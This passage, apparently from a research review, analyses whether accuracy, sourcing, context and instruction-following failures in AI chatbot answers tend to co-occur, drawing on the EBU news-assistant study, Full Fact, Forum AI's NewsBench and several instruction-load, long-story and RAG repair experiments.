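### Hard and fast-changing questions

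On questions about changing events, accuracy failures probably tend to occur alongside sourcing and context failures, because the search may return old pages and a complete answer has to explain what has changed since. In the EBU study, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When asked who the pope was, it named Francis and added that he had died in April 2025.

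Difficulty varied widely between the 30 questions. 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Answers on the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and on the US bombing of Yemen also often had problems, while those on Musk's birthplace had few.

Even so, differences between questions probably explain only a small part of the overlap. The EBU published rates for the six worst and six best questions. If the other 18 were spread evenly between 18% and 38%, and the risks on all three criteria were proportional to these rates, each pair of failures would coincide about 14% more often than under independence. That would lower the share of answers with any problem by roughly 1.5 percentage points, out of a gap of 7.5. However, these rates are averages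 over many languages and four assistants, so questions that were hard only for some of them can go unnoticed.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact has since tested chatbots more directly on changing facts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The first phase covered 22 questions, mostly about British public life. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations.

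Each of these mistakes can make an answer fail more than one criterion. An outdated benefit rate is both untimely and inaccurate, and stating a rule that applies only in England is inaccurate partly because the answer omits that caveat. Full Fact's overview describes the weaknesses one criterion at a time and gives no joint rates. Any joint count would need to separate answers in which one mistake fails two criteria from answers that contain two mistakes. The benchmark repeats each question daily, so an evaluator could compare failures within the same question, which holds most of its difficulty fixed.

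### Subject and language

Language could link sourcing and accuracy failures if an assistant finds fewer good pages in a less common language and also reads them less well. The EBU found that assistants were more likely to include no links when they answered in languages other than English. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne complained that assistants relied heavily on the Ukrainian Wikipedia, which it said often contains errors.

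Rates varied between broadcasters from 8% to 40% for accuracy, 14% to 51% for sourcing and 4% to 24% for context. This variation combines the effects of language, local news coverage and how strict each newsroom was, and the EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries. Still, the ranges limit how much these factors could contribute to the 7.5-point gap. If the rates were spread evenly over the ranges, and the same broadcasters were highest on all three criteria, these factors would account for a little under 2 percentage points. Subtracting this and the contribution of differences between questions leaves more than half of the gap for causes within individual answers, such as one bad source, and for overlapping definitions and halo effects.

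A question's subject seems to affect the quality of an answer's sources more than its accuracy. In *Introducing NewsBench*, the company Forum AI reports on its own benchmark, which covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots to questions about the news. Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 15% of all answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, compared with 35% of answers on foreign policy. About 30% of all answers contained a factual error, compared with about a third of those on subjects relevant to the US midterm elections.

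Neither Claude nor Grok made errors much more often on finance than across all subjects, although Forum AI calls finance a weak spot for accuracy. Errors appeared in 43% of Claude's finance answers and 41% of its answers overall. For Grok, the rates were 37% and 43%. If subject changes the risk of a poor source but hardly changes the risk of an error, it can't do much to make the two failures occur together.

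In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts in 15 countries scored paragraphs from eight chatbots on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. Comparing the joint scores across countries could help separate the effects of language from those of subject. Neutrality and balance scores would probably be correlated whatever the cause, because a one-sided paragraph can lose points on both.

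### Weak models

The available rankings of models differ by quality dimension. In Forum AI's results, Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained an error. Only about 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, but it cited state-controlled outlets in 51% of its answers on foreign policy, more than any other chatbot. A model that was bad at everything would link all failures in pooled data, but these rankings don't support such a simple explanation.

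This is roughly the reverse of the citation trade-off that Seo and colleagues found, in which Claude models were faithful to poor sources and OpenAI's models were less faithful to better ones. The two studies used different questions and model versions, and accuracy differs from faithfulness to a source. The contrast suggests a provider's strengths depend a lot on how the evaluator defines each dimension.

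The EBU data have a similar pattern. Gemini was by far the worst assistant for sourcing but had the fewest problems with general accuracy, while Copilot did well on sourcing but worst on context. Assistants also improved on some dimensions without improving on others. Between two rounds of grading by the BBC, Gemini's rate of significant problems fell from 46% to 25% for accuracy and from 36% to 5% for context, but stayed at about 47% for sourcing. Copilot's rate fell from 27% to 10% for sourcing but barely changed for context. The BBC graded only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so the figures for a single assistant are imprecise.

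Model quality can still link failures when the models differ enough and the dimensions require similar skills. Tests of how well models follow instructions provide the clearest example.

### Many requirements in one request

Each added requirement gives a model one more thing to track while writing, which could raise the risk of failing each of the others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested this by giving 15 models one to 12 constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked every constraint by fixed rules, so no judge could create a halo effect.

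The average pass rate per constraint fell from about 72% with one constraint to 40.7% with eight, a relative drop of about 8% for each constraint added. Because the experiment varied the number of constraints directly and found no difference in their underlying difficulty, this is good evidence that having more constraints caused the failures.

The load links failures only weakly, though. Suppose half of all requests have two constraints and half have eight. By Vasileva's formula, each constraint fails in 34% of requests in the first group and 59% in the second. The chance that two constraints both fail is only 8% higher than the product of their pooled failure rates.

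Vasileva also measured the links that remain when the number of constraints is fixed. For each of 601 pairs of constraints, Vasileva calculated phi within each model and took the median across models. These medians averaged 0.067, and 54% were between −0.05 and 0.05. The links remained mainly because several constraints depended on the same feature of the text, so one wrong sentence count could break all of them.

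Vasileva's claim that failures are nearly independent is fair for pairs of constraints within a model. But multiplying the separate pass rates, which Vasileva says gives approximately the chance of passing everything, works badly for eight constraints. With a pass rate of 40.7% on each, the product is 0.08%, but models satisfied all eight in 5.7% of responses, about 75 times as often.

Weak correlations between pairs explain some of this excess because their effects add up. If a shared cause gave every pair a phi of 0.067, the chance of passing all eight constraints would be about 0.5% under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial), which is six times the product. Pooling very different models adds to the excess. GPT-5.5 passed 79.8% of its constraints and Kimi K2.6 passed 15.5%, so most of the perfect responses come from a few strong models. Some requests also combined easy constraints.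 An evaluator who finds negligible correlations between pairs should therefore still count how often responses pass every constraint.

A second experiment showed a similar pattern. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. The share of responses that followed every instruction fell much faster than the pass rate for single instructions. With five instructions, 57.4% of responses followed all of them according to a rule-based check, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o as a judge. With more instructions, the figures fell to 21.3% and 65.7%, so a study that relied on the judge would have missed most of the decline.

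Both experiments test mainly format and wording, which a program can check, so they don't show that asking for more makes a model choose worse sources or misreport them. The EBU study provides one hint of this. Its questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, often naming the broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU suspects the instruction caused this. If so, an added requirement damaged sourcing but not general accuracy, where Gemini did best.

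### Long texts

Longer texts have more room for every kind of error. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions in five categories. Factual errors, such as a character's eyes changing color, were correlated with errors in characterization (0.304), world-building (0.255) and timeline or plot (0.176). Style errors were almost uncorrelated with the other four categories.

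Li and colleagues suggest that the correlated errors share a mechanism, such as losing track of people and objects. Story length may also be a cause, because the number of errors rose roughly in line with it, with a correlation of 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Pooling also affects the correlations between errors, which combine stories from many models with very different error rates.

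The result for style is weaker evidence against both explanations than it looks. Longer stories and weaker models should produce more style errors too, so the near-zero correlations seem to point to a separate cause. But most models made very few style errors, and a rare failure can't correlate strongly with a common one.

To check the grader, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The grader found 55% of them, while two professional novelists found 17.1%. If the grader's misses were unrelated across categories, the true correlations are higher than the published ones. The strongest published correlation is still modest, at 0.304, which means factual errors account for about 9% of the variation in characterization errors.

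### Causes that trade one failure for another

Differences in answer length can make incompleteness and false statements less likely to occur together. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to cover more of the important facts, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 in one batch and 0.72 in another. If longer answers also contain more errors, as the longer stories did, a short answer is more likely to be incomplete but less likely to contain a false statement.

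Copilot fits part of this pattern. Its answers were the shortest of the four, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT blamed for its high rate of context problems. Copilot also used the fewest direct quotations and had significant problems in only 4% of the answers that contained them, compared with 20% for Gemini. But even with shorter answers, its general accuracy was no better than average.

An accurate answer can mislead by leaving something out. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of those events, so the finding was 25 out of 29. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can have their facts right but lack context and judgement.

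Repairing answers can also create a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of fixing unsupported claims in 916 answers. One claim combined an unsupported date with a correctly reported prison sentence. Deleting the claim removed both, while the other methods kept the supported half. Overall, the methods that could rewrite text left more unsupported content than deletion did. Deleting unsupported claims across many answers would reduce unfaithfulness but increase incompleteness, often in the same answers.

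The repair that wrote new text reduced the share of answers with unsupported claims by 28.4 percentage points when Qwen was the judge, but by 1.5 points when Gemma was. Under all three judges, it left more answers with unsupported claims than deletion did.

Scoring rules can also produce trade-offs. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes a competition in which a sentence without a citation scores zero for citation recall. Removing a bad citation raises precision, but if it was the sentence's only citation, the sentence may lose any partial credit for recall. A system tuned for one score would then do worse on the other, even though its text hadn't changed.

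### Comparing the studies

| Study | Unit | Grader or check | Do failures occur together? | Evidence of a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Whole answer | Journalists | More than expected, in all four assistants | Association only |
| Seo and colleagues | Citation | GPT-4o mini | Slightly less for faithfulness and source quality; more for faithfulness and fit | Association only |
| Li and colleagues | Story | o4-mini | More for factual and related errors; near zero for style | Association only |
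| Vasileva | Response to one request | Fixed rules | Slightly more, within models | Experiment shows that load raises failure rates, not that it links them |
| *In RAG We Trust?* | Answer | Correct answer or abstention | Missing answers without invented claims | Experiment on one model |
| *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Answer | Three language models | Repair trades unsupported content for lost content | Experiment |
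| Forum AI | Whole answer | Calibrated AI judges | Unknown; model rankings differ by dimension | Association between averages only |

The link between evidence and decisions in the medical benchmark is also only an association.

The overlap between failures seems to depend more on the unit graded than on the grader. Failures overlap more in whole answers and stories than in single citations, whether people or models do the grading. We would expect this if many causes of failure affect an entire answer, and also because a longer answer has more chances to fail on every dimension. But only the citation study graded the same material at both levels with the same criteria, and its answer-level figures give just the minimum overlap.

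The experiments provide the best evidence of causes, but most of them examine single failures or trade-offs. None varies the sources for a fixed set of questions and counts how often faithfulness, source quality and query fit fail in the same answer. Bad sources are a plausible explanation for much of the overlap in the EBU study, but the evidence for this is individual examples, such as the satirical radio segment, rather than a measured effect.
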